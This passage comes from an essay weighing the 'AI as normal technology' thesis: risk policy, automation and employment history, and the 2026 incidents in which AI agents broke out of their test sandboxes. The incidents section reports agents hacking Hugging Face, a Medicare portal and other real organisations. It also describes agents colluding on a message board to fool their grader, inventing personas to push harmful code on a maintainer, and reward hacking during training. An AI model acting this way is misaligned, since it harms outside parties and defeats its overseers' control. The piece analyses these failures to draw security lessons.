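p × L + B > C

If securing hospital computers costs $10 billion and saves $12 billion by stopping ordinary criminals, it is worth doing even if p is zero.

AI Futures replies that refusing to estimate the risk doesn't free a government from judging it, because a government that rejects the licensing scheme is acting as if the risk were below 1 per cent. It cites March 2020, when some commentators thought a global pandemic was too speculative to plan for because nobody had yet shown that the new coronavirus would spread in other countries as it had in Wuhan.

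Narayanan and Kapoor treat catastrophic misalignment differently because they consider it a speculative risk, meaning one that further research might show to be zero. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements effectively ruled that out. More observation is unlikely to settle the risk of nuclear war this way. Critics at AI Futures find the distinction incoherent, since forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too, and an unknown fact about a leader's plans could be decisive. The asteroid example supports spending on research, but it is a poor guide to how long governments can wait for the results, because astronomers knew the date of the possible impact and nobody knows when an AI catastrophe might happen.

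### The case against nonproliferation

Nonproliferation means limiting who may build, release or obtain capable AI models, to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would concentrate power in a few companies and leave society depending on a single safeguard. They also argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

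The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's view of jobs but thought AI's unexpected abilities justified "extraordinary" government action. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), which they published in their newsletter on 21 May, Kapoor and Narayanan call a measure extraordinary if it restricts people before they have done harm, falls on people other than the wrongdoers, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They argue that the more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs.

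They placed voluntary government testing of new models fairly low on this scale and said it could give defenders time to prepare. An executive order set up such testing twelve days later. They called export controls on chips modest. They did not discuss the Commerce Department's June restriction on two Anthropic models, but by their criteria it would rank much higher, because the executive acted alone and every customer lost access.

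In the same essay, Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that attackers can do harm without the slow reorganisation that other users need. Their case for safety therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, rather than on slow diffusion.

Kapoor and Narayanan think history favours the defenders in cybersecurity. Programs that find software flaws automatically have outperformed people for years. Anyone could download them, but defenders gained more, partly because they had better access to the systems being tested. Kapoor and Narayanan grant that the early internet was painful, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, and they expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. They recommend paying experts to attack these systems and report the flaws. To guard against biological attacks, they recommend better screening of orders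 for synthetic biology and closer tracking of dangerous materials. These measures would also help against attackers who use no AI.

They add that nonproliferation has become harder to enforce. They estimate that freely available models lag the best private ones by a few months at most, and they argue that AI has no close equivalent to the physical materials that help inspectors control nuclear weapons. A government that wanted to keep a capability from the public for years would have to restrict open-weight models, then perhaps research and the movement of researchers.

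Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, reaches a similar view in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* without assuming slow progress. She takes seriously the danger that many people will gain access to catastrophic capabilities, but she calls strict nonproliferation "both ineffective and freedom-damaging" and also prefers resilience. People can therefore support this part of the normal-technology programme without accepting the whole thesis.

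A few months can still be valuable, as the earlier example of a company with a growing backlog of software flaws suggests. It is less certain that defenders would use the time well. Resilience needs money from legislatures and cooperation among agencies, firms and local services. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American federal government is bad at this, and warn that it may be forced into harsher measures if it doesn't improve. A minister choosing between the two policies should compare a leaky restriction with the resilience programme the government would deliver, which may be much weaker than the one Kapoor and Narayanan describe.

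Writers at the AI Futures Project question whether wide access to AI makes a society more resilient. They ask whether sanctions on terrorists would be easier to tighten in a country with a few large banks or in one with thousands of cryptocurrencies. They do not want to ban open models while leaving the big companies alone, and would rather regulate those companies or have America and China agree to slow down.

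### Who decides what becomes normal

Audrey Watters, who writes about education and technology, rejects the thesis in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), although she thinks that people who fear superintelligence vastly exaggerate what AI can do. She objects to the word "normal" because it places AI in a story in which technology always moves in one direction, which people call progress.

She draws on *Forces of Production*, David Noble's history of industrial automation in post-war America. Noble found that corporate and military interests shaped the machines, and he rejected the idea that engineers were independent agents of progress. On this view, asking how quickly AI will spread skips the question of who decided that it should.

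Narayanan and Kapoor share more of this view than their title suggests. They reject technological determinism, the belief that a technology's nature fixes its effects on society, and argue that people and institutions can choose very different futures. They also list concentrated power and mass surveillance among AI's risks. However, they advise governments to promote the diffusion of AI. If a school refuses chatbots because its teachers think pupils learn better without them, an official following that advice might see the refusal as a barrier to remove, while Watters would see it as a legitimate choice.

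In a review for Jotwell, the legal scholar Paul Ohm argues that AI will strengthen companies that are already too powerful, and that an emphasis on resilience does not address this cause of harm. He still prefers the word "normal" because it puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that the coming decades will be unlike all earlier history. That rule is reasonable for an academic debate but less suitable for a fire brigade, which has to respond before anyone has proved that a building is burning. Most governments deciding about AI are somewhere between the two, and how much proof they should demand depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

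### What would count against the thesis

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reduced the thesis to what they called a very weak claim. They argued that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, so society has many chances to intervene between a new capability and its effects. They told readers not to become more sympathetic to the thesis because they found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing, or less sympathetic if somebody announced a breakthrough the next day. This fits their view that even rapid technical progress will have slow effects, but it excludes most of the evidence that AI companies announce.

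In 2025, the AI Futures group complained that it could not get a specific timeline from Narayanan and Kapoor. That November, the two groups published a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with some clearer tests. The statement defines strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best of them, but faster and more cheaply. Both groups agreed that if companies developed and deployed such AI within ten years, the normal-technology view would have failed or stopped being useful. Narayanan and Kapoor also said they expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

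The main tests stood as follows in autumn 2026:

| Observation that would count against the thesis | Has it occurred? |
|---|---|
| Strong AGI in use within a decade | Not on the joint statement's demanding definition |
| AI transforms the economy in years instead of decades | Not yet, judging by productivity |
| Recursive self-improvement | Disputed; AI companies use AI in their research, but people still direct it |
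| AI clearly beats trained teams at political forecasting, or at persuading people against their own interests | Unsettled |
| AI agents work alone for long periods before strong AGI arrives | Yes, for certain kinds of task |
| AI does serious harm before anyone deploys it | Arguably |

Studies of persuasion often measure whether people change an opinion or give money to charity, and neither is clearly against their interests. That prediction could therefore still be correct even if there were strong evidence that AI persuades better than experts.

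The prediction about AI agents has held up less well. The joint statement predicted that, before strong AGI, AI would not be able to operate autonomously for long periods. Google later claimed that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor and Narayanan examined that claim with three co-authors in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, on 22 May 2026. They objected that the "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines and that Google had not released the code or checked whether the agents had copied it. But they still concluded that the experiment added to "mounting evidence" that agents could work almost alone for very long periods on certain kinds of task.

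They did not mention the earlier prediction or withdraw any others. The AI Futures authors had signed it too, so its failure counts against both sides. It counts more against Narayanan and Kapoor, because a tool that someone uses for one job at a time is easier to supervise than one that works for days without getting stuck.

Both May essays appeared before the July break-in that Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes. OpenAI later traced the break-in to its own agents, which it was testing and which no customer was using yet. The incident bears on the claim that harm comes from deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably answer that running agents able to reach the internet is a form of deployment. But deployment would then begin inside the company, before there is a product to regulate, and governments would have fewer chances to intervene than the four stages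 suggest.

A commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes another possible test. Narayanan reportedly said he would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Whether today's agents meet that standard depends on how often an assistant may fail and still count as working. In the joint statement, both groups thought that even in 2029 AI might sometimes fail to book a simple flight and then lie about it. They also said that AI would soon match or exceed human experts on most existing tests, so record scores alone aren't evidence for either view.

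theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, proposes that only one disagreement matters, which is whether AI will become better than people at everything. If it does, this pseudonymous critic argues, it will also take any new jobs that it creates, since it will do those better as well. The argument assumes that whoever does a job best ends up doing it. Narayanan and Kapoor reject that step, because laws, liability and old habits can keep people in a job long after a machine could do it better. Such barriers can last for decades, although employers who could save a great deal of money would have a strong reason to attack them.

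Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if they are wrong, they will probably be entirely wrong. Their own guide gives reason to doubt this, since it says that the arguments about the economy and about safety are largely separate and that a reader can accept one without the other, as Thompson did. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably "closer to right than wrong" about the labour market of 2035, but still expects AI to change what it means to be human. So far the evidence supports the economic argument much better than the claim that control will be easy.

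### Policies that suit both views

The joint statement contains more agreement on policy than the opposing titles suggest. AI Futures had already described Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies".

| Policy | Narayanan and Kapoor | AI Futures authors |
|---|---|---|
| Required transparency, independent audits, whistleblower protection | For | For |
| More technical expertise in government | For | For |
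| Research on alignment | For, alongside other controls | For, and essential before strong AGI |
| AI in sole charge of critical systems | Against | Against for now |
| Wider use of AI in the economy | For | For |
| Limits on who may develop or release advanced models | Mostly against | More favourable |

Both groups think that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They also agree that it would be dangerous for a company to improve its AI rapidly in secret, though only the AI Futures group expects recursive self-improvement to produce an explosion in capability. They want companies to publish their latest capabilities, safety incidents and test results quickly.

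Several of these policies go further than light-touch regulation. For example, independent auditors would examine frontier models during training, before anyone had used them or suffered any harm. An official who cites "normal technology" as a reason to regulate only proven harms is therefore not following the paper's recommendations.

Most of the policies that both groups support produce information, and the groups would probably use it differently. Suppose an auditor finds that an unreleased model can break into hospital networks. Narayanan and Kapoor would want the hospitals warned and their systems repaired, perhaps with a short delay in the release to allow time for this. The AI Futures group would be more willing to slow down the company and its competitors. The joint statement leaves open who, if anyone, could stop the release.

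## Does the history of machines and jobs say what AI will do to work?

Machines have been taking over people's work for more than two centuries, yet most working-age adults in rich countries still have jobs. ITIF cites this record as a reason not to fear mass unemployment from AI. Many politicians and executives likewise expect AI to destroy some jobs and create others, because machines always have. Whether the record applies to AI depends on why people found new work in the past and whether the same causes would operate again.

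### How saving labour can create jobs

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, offer the explanation that economists now use most. They treat production as a set of tasks that firms divide between people and machines. Automation can then change the demand for workers in three ways:

- Displacement: a machine takes over a task, so firms need fewer people for it.
- Productivity: the product gets cheaper, so customers buy more of it or spend the savings on something else, and firms need more people for the tasks that machines don't do.
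- Reinstatement: new tasks appear in which people have an advantage over machines.

In this model, displacement can outweigh the gains. A machine only slightly cheaper than the worker it replaces is bad for employment, because the worker loses the task and customers save almost nothing. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that American employment grew more slowly in the three decades before their paper because displacement sped up, reinstatement weakened and productivity grew more slowly.

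The productivity effect depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls, which economists call the elasticity of demand. Suppose translators take an hour per page and charge $40 a page, and customers buy 1,000 pages a week. AI halves the time per page, and competition halves the price. If the elasticity is 1, sales rise in the same proportion as the price falls, so customers now buy 2,000 pages a week.

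| Elasticity of demand | Pages sold at $20 | Hours of work | Change in work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,414 | 707 | −29% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,000 | none |
| 1.5 | 2,828 | 1,414 | +41% |

The general rule is

new hours ÷ old hours = s^(1−ε)

where s is the share of the original labour that each page still needs, here one half, and ε is the elasticity. The rule assumes that labour is the only cost. If wages make up only half the cost of a page, the price falls by just a quarter, and translators keep their hours only if the elasticity is at least 2.4.

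Demand for the same product can be elastic in one period and inelastic in another. James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, found that American mills automated 98 per cent of the labour needed to make a yard of cotton cloth during the nineteenth century, while the number of factory weavers rose. Most people owned few clothes and bought many more as cloth got cheaper. Once they had enough, further savings of labour reduced the number of weaving jobs. Nobody knows which of these stages most of the work that AI can do has reached. A company needs only one audit a year however cheap audits become, but it might want much more software if the price fell. Demirer and colleagues found that app marketplaces gained new apps but no extra use, which gives some reason to doubt that even software demand would grow this way.

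### Job titles that did not exist in 1940

The best-known evidence for reinstatement comes from David Autor of MIT and his co-authors, who compared eight decades of job titles in the US Census. Their central estimate, as reported in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026), is that about 60 per cent of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. Among professionals the share was 74 per cent.

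That much new work took 78 years to accumulate, longer than anyone's career. The estimate doesn't show whether the people who lost the old jobs got the new ones, or how many of the new titles exist because of machines. The pace is uncertain too. On Autor's measure, titles added in the 1980s made up 3.8 per cent of work in 1990, and titles added in the 1990s made up 11.4 per cent in 2000, which suggests that computers took a while to create new occupations. But the economist Jeffrey Lin, using a different list of titles for each decade, found a fall, from 8.2 per cent in 1990 to 4.4 per cent in 2000. Autor and his colleagues also concluded that automation had reduced demand for workers more strongly since 1980, while inventions that complement workers had not raised it any more strongly than before.

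New jobs often appear at different employers from those cutting staff. Esposito and Zhang, who work for the AI company micro1, used Census records to separate new firms from existing ones. Between 1982 and 1998, American firms in their first year added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms lost a net average of nearly a million. This is partly because a firm that starts with no employees can only add them. Better evidence is that by 1998, firms that had hired their first employee in 1978 or later supplied 42 per cent of payroll jobs. Someone who judged the computer's effect on work by watching the large employers of 1978 would have missed most of the new jobs.

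### Bank tellers and cash machines

Optimists often cite American bank tellers. By Bessen's account, cash machines helped reduce the number of tellers in an average urban branch from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened 43 per cent more urban branches. The remaining tellers handled less cash and spent more time selling loans and credit cards, and the national number of tellers grew slightly.

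On those two figures alone, urban branches would have employed about 7 per cent fewer tellers. Banks also opened some of the new branches because Congress and the states were removing laws that had kept them from expanding across state lines. Still, tellers kept their jobs for decades after a machine began to do their most familiar task.

Then customers began to bank on their phones. The US had more than half a million tellers around 2010 and roughly 350,000 by 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which expected the decline to continue. Cash machines had done part of a teller's job and made branches cheaper to run, but phone apps removed most customers' reason to visit one. The reassuring history of tellers up to 2010 is therefore poor evidence that workers who keep their jobs through one technology will keep them through the next.

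### Engels' pause

Even if new work appears, it may pay little more than the old for a long time. The economic historian Robert Allen found in 2009 that British output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages, meaning wages relative to prices, rose by only 12 per cent, or about 0.2 per cent a year. Allen called the period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory towns in 1845. Over the next sixty years real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123 per cent compared with 90 per cent.

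Allen argued that the new industries needed a great deal of capital, which raised profits at the expense of wages. Factory owners reinvested the profits, and wages rose once there was enough capital for everyone to work with. Other historians dispute how long the pause lasted. Gregory Clark's figures show wages rising earlier and faster than Allen's do. Britain also fought France for much of the period, and its population was growing quickly, so machines were not the only reason wages lagged. Steam can't have been the main reason, since Crafts found that it added almost nothing to growth before about 1830.

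Averages also hide what happened to particular trades. Mechanical spinning made yarn cheap in the late eighteenth century, and people who wove it by hand became busier and better paid. Power looms then replaced them. Britain had around 240,000 handloom weavers in the 1820s and fewer than 50,000 by 1850. Those who stayed earned a fraction of what weavers once had, and the recovery after 1840 came too late to help most of the weavers.

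### The argument from horses

The Nobel-winning economist Wassily Leontief suggested in the early 1980s that people might lose their place in the economy as horses had. For most of the nineteenth century, engines increased demand for horses, because railways carried more goods and horses had to haul them to and from the stations. The number of horses and mules in the United States rose about sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million. An observer in 1900 could have cited sixty years of evidence that engines create work for horses. But the number peaked at about 26 million before 1920, then fell to around 3 million by 1960 as farmers and hauliers bought tractors and lorries.

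The economy of 1960 had far more work to do than the economy of 1900, including many tasks that nobody had thought of earlier. Horses got almost none of it, because engines could do the new tasks more cheaply too. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's terms, reinstatement helps people only if they have an advantage in the new tasks, and AI that could learn any new task as fast as a person would remove that advantage. theahura made this argument against Narayanan and Kapoor. The history of human employment can't refute it, because no earlier machine could learn most new jobs.

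Economists have several replies. One is that people, unlike horses, own property, vote and spend money. They can own shares in an AI company or receive benefits paid for by taxing one. That is a good reason to think people could live well without jobs, but whether they would depends on politics and on who owns the machines. Making this argument also means conceding Leontief's point about work. Another reply is that customers will keep paying for a human in some roles, as they do for live musicians even though recordings are cheap. This is surely true of some jobs, though probably not of translation or bookkeeping.

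The most general reply is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from dividing work even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can draft ten contracts or handle two difficult phone calls, and a person can draft one contract or handle one call. The AI is better at both, but in the time it takes to handle a call it could draft five contracts, while the person could draft only one in the time they take. If computing power is scarce, it makes sense to have the AI draft contracts and the person take calls.

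Comparative advantage means that the person has something useful to do, but not that she can live on the pay. Nobody will pay her more for a call than the cost of the half hour the AI would need to take it. If the AI's time costs $40 an hour, she can earn at most $20 an hour, and if it falls to $1, at most 50 cents. Contracts and calls would also become cheaper for her, but food and rent might not. Horses still had a comparative advantage in some work in 1950, but for most of them that work was worth less than their feed.

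Much therefore depends on how scarce computing power remains. The economist Robin Hanson points out in *AI is Acceleration* that people could multiply AI systems very quickly. He expects that once these systems can replace almost all human labour, wages will fall to what it costs to keep an AI running, well below what a person needs to live. He advises people to insure themselves against suddenly losing their jobs. In Restrepo's 2025 model of an economy where machines can do all valuable work, pay also settles at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same job, and labour's share of national income shrinks towards zero.

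Today's employment figures can show whether AI has begun to displace workers, and which ones, but they cannot confirm or refute the argument from horses, because present AI still needs people to direct and check much of its work.

### Young workers since ChatGPT

The most detailed American evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its payroll records to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how far language models could take over their tasks, then compared employment in each group before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

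They found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6 per cent, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. If both sets of occupations had started with 100 young workers, the exposed set would now have 89, which is 19 per cent fewer than the 110 in the other. A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

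Employers hired fewer of these young people, but few lost a job they already had. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly used Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them and did not appear where they mostly used it to help with their own work, roughly as the task model predicts.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and some of their checks weaken the case. When they adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the estimated decline in the most exposed fifth falls from 18 percentage points to 9. Something else may have hurt young graduates, or AI may be good at the kind of knowledge people learn in college, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. ADP's data also show a larger gap than national surveys do. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed fifth fell behind the least exposed by 13 points in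 ADP's payroll sample but by only 2 in the American Community Survey, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

Tucker's *You're (not) Hired*, a 2026 Census Bureau working paper, used government payroll records to compare industries within each state. It found that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 per cent in the fifth of industries most exposed to AI over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Hiring dropped immediately, which is a little hard to explain if AI was the cause, because few firms had reorganised anything around a chatbot by early 2023.

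Other studies find less evidence that AI is affecting jobs. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) reports that Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent American college graduates. This may be consistent with the payroll data, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café isn't counted as unemployed or as a young programmer. In *Class of 2026*, the Economic Policy Institute doubts that AI explains the weak job market, noting that unemployment has also risen over three years for young people without degrees, whose work is less exposed to AI. For whole workforces, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible effect on employment.

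### Remote work as a rival explanation

Many of the jobs most exposed to AI can also be done from home. Remote work, which spread during the pandemic, may make juniors less attractive to hire because they are harder to supervise at a distance and learn more slowly without colleagues nearby.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, tested this with records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They measured how exposed each occupation was to AI and to remote work, and found that the two were closely correlated (0.77). When they considered only one of them, high exposure predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they included both, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and often could not be distinguished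 from zero.

The timing gives them some support. The Harvard economist David Deming said in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that the decline in junior hiring seems to have begun about six months before ChatGPT's release. Joshua Mask's study, described in Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026), found lower earnings for new workers in occupations suited to remote work and no consistent harm from exposure to AI.

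Brynjolfsson and colleagues answered by adding Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to the payroll analysis. The decline for young workers in the most exposed fifth shrank only from 18 points to 15. They also found a gap in exposed jobs that people can't do from home, such as receptionist, filing clerk and bank teller. Tellers are an awkward example, since phone banking was eliminating their jobs well before 2022. But remote work can't easily explain a fall in hiring of receptionists, or a gap that was still widening in 2026. Remote work probably explains some of the early decline, while AI is a better candidate for the later part. Lambert and Schindler, whose data stop in 2025, say their results don't rule out strong effects of AI on employment.

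Managers' plans suggest that the pressure on juniors will continue. In the summer of 2026, Rost and Stephany surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms, most of them probably chief executives. The managers expected AI to reduce hiring of experienced staff over the next two years, and hiring of juniors even more. In an experiment within the survey, each manager imagined needing extra capacity for either standardised work or work that required judgement. Those who imagined work that required judgement were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a junior, by about half a point on a five-point scale. These answers are only intentions, but they suggest that a junior's risk depends on the work she does as well as her age.

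### Help during the transition

None of the historical cases went smoothly for displaced workers, even where the long-run results were good. How much workers suffer depends partly on how quickly the technology improves. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a sudden gain in AI's efficiency cuts paid hours by 4.6 per cent at once, while the same gain spread over seven years cuts them by only about a quarter of a per cent. Firms need time to expand and launch new products, and they can keep up if AI improves gradually. The model assumes that people will still have tasks to move to, so it is not evidence against Leontief.

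Governments can help workers through a transition without predicting how long it will last, but the help has to reach the people affected. Traditional programmes serve people who have lost a job. Unemployment insurance in the United States generally requires a record of earnings, and retraining schemes often start with a layoff. If AI mainly reduces entry-level hiring, it hurts people who were never hired, and they may qualify for neither.

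Supporting entry-level training may therefore be more useful. A firm pays to train a junior, but a competitor can hire her away once she is good, so firms tend to train too few people even in normal times. AI adds to the problem by doing the simple tasks juniors used to learn from. A subsidy for apprenticeships or first jobs would address this whether the cause is AI or remote work, although some of the money would go to firms that would have hired anyway. If remote work is the main cause, better supervision and more days in the office might be enough. Lambert and Schindler think more drastic policies would be necessary if the main cause were AI.

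## Does experience with software failures and attacks cover AI agents?

The history of jobs mostly concerns machines that worked as their owners intended, but engineers and regulators have also learned a lot from computing's long record of failures and attacks. If AI belongs to the computing revolution, those lessons should apply to AI agents too. In several incidents in the summer of 2026, agents broke into other people's computers or tried to, which tested whether the lessons apply.

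### Three failures and what engineers learned

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself across the early internet. He had designed it to copy itself even onto some machines that already had it, and the copies piled up until the machines could do little else. By a rough estimate, the Morris worm reached 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then connected. A friend of Morris's sent out instructions for stopping it, but the clogged network delayed them. Programmers at Berkeley and MIT soon produced repairs, but many sites could not get them because they had disconnected from the network to escape the worm. Within weeks the US Defense Department's research agency funded a response centre, CERT, at Carnegie Mellon University, to collect reports of such attacks and pass on the remedies.

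The Therac-25, a Canadian radiation therapy machine, gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and several of them died. One fault appeared only when the operator corrected a typing mistake within a few seconds. An older model had the same software fault, but physical devices cut off its beam when the settings were wrong. The manufacturer left those devices out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. It told hospitals that the machine could not have caused an overdose, until a physicist and an operator in Texas reproduced the fault. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published the standard investigation in 1993, independently of the company.

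Knight Capital, an American share-trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. A technician had copied new code to only seven of its eight servers, and the eighth began running an abandoned function that kept placing orders. The Securities and Exchange Commission found that Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the other seven servers, which then failed in the same way.

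Accidents like these taught engineers to isolate programs so that a fault cannot spread, to limit each program's permissions under the principle of least privilege, to report incidents to a body that can warn others, and to let someone other than the maker investigate. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out least privilege in 1975, before all three cases.

### What the agents did

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It ran the tests without the filters it uses in its public products, in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be closed off from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents began to reach the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data, ran their own code on its servers and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI didn't connect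 its agents with the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the agents' messages and written reasoning for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about the program that marked their work, so that they could trick it into passing them.

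OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs. At one organisation they reached several hundred rows of live data. In another incident, harmful code that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 outside computers.

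The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar experience with agents that it had deliberately connected to the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

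In June, OpenAI asked an AI agent to research public spending on medicine, and the agent broke into an Australian government website even though the task was not a hacking test. When the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, refused it some information, it found a way around the refusal and reached internal file names as well as public statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The incident could still be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

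### Causes that computing already knew

Much of what went wrong would have been familiar to an engineer in 2012.

| What went wrong in 2026 | Earlier parallel |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's test machines had internet access that staff believed was off | The Therac-25's makers trusted a single safeguard |
| OpenAI's staff saw warnings but let the tests run | Knight's staff ignored 97 emails |
| Many of OpenAI's agents shared one password-like credential | The Morris worm exploited trust between machines |
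| OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare break-in after 83 days | The Therac-25's makers denied the overdoses |
| Agents used methods that nobody wrote or requested | None close |
| Agents organised themselves into teams | Partial: trading programs in the 2010 "flash crash" |
| Agents acted on a guess about whether they were in a test | Partial: Volkswagen's emissions software |

In Anthropic's case, the company mistakenly told its models that they had no internet access. Its testing contractor's machines were connected to the internet, and neither company noticed. The models then got into real systems by basic methods, such as trying weak passwords.

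OpenAI had about six weeks of warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June responders traced a monitoring alert to the hacking tests, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. A week later the agents overloaded an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the problems it had found, and resumed the tests on 7 July.

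Reporting was slow too. According to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the break-in happened on 19 June and OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed the responsible agency's address for public tip-offs. Agency staff first saw the email the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office learned of the break-in nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the response "was not good enough", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He agreed that the break-in might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had said nothing. By then the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Australia is considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI said it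 would welcome.

All this supports the computing comparison. Old precautions would have prevented some of the harm and shortened the rest. They worked where people followed them, as when the maintainer read the code before accepting it. OpenAI concluded that isolation and minimal permissions remain "as vital as ever". However, the companies do not blame security alone. In July, Anthropic said its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it still blamed its security but also blamed two faults in the models: they explained away evidence that their targets were real, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

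### Actions that nobody wrote

Most programs that receive an impossible task stop with an error message, but OpenAI's agents kept going. OpenAI's hacking test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and some of those are probably impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board.

The persistence came from training. Developers reward a model when it completes a task, and the training procedure reinforces whatever it did to earn the reward. In one of OpenAI's training exercises, an agent had to set a social media post to a particular time, but the website did not allow this. The agent took control of the underlying computer and changed the time there. The marking program gave it full credit, which made similar behaviour more likely in later tasks. OpenAI found that such behaviour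 increased during one of the training runs that produced the model that led the attack.

Anthropic tested this explanation by training a model on 80 real exercises that models could pass by cheating, then putting it in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The original model and several of Anthropic's public models did not go as far. The result fits what OpenAI found in its records, though Anthropic was studying its own products, and in simulations rather than on the internet. A badly designed exercise is an ordinary programming fault, but a mistake in a task about social media can make a model more willing to break into computers during a very different task.

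Cooperation among agents also weakens isolation. Suppose a barrier stops all but one in 10,000 attempts, and 20,000 agents each try once. On average, two will get through. If the agents work separately, the barrier still stops the other 19,998. But if one of the two posts its method where the rest can read it, the rest soon get through too. This is roughly what happened in July, when one agent posted Hugging Face passwords or similar credentials it had found online, and others used them.

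Computer programs have affected each other in unplanned ways before. On 6 May 2010 automated trading programs reacted to one another's orders, and American share prices fell by about 9 per cent before mostly recovering within the hour. Regulators responded by halting trade in any share whose price moves too fast, which they could do without understanding every program. A similar automatic stop would make sense for agents, but agents can also recruit each other, which the trading programs could not. On OpenAI's message board, some agents asked others to run experiments that would help the group but probably ruin their own chances of passing, and a number of them did.

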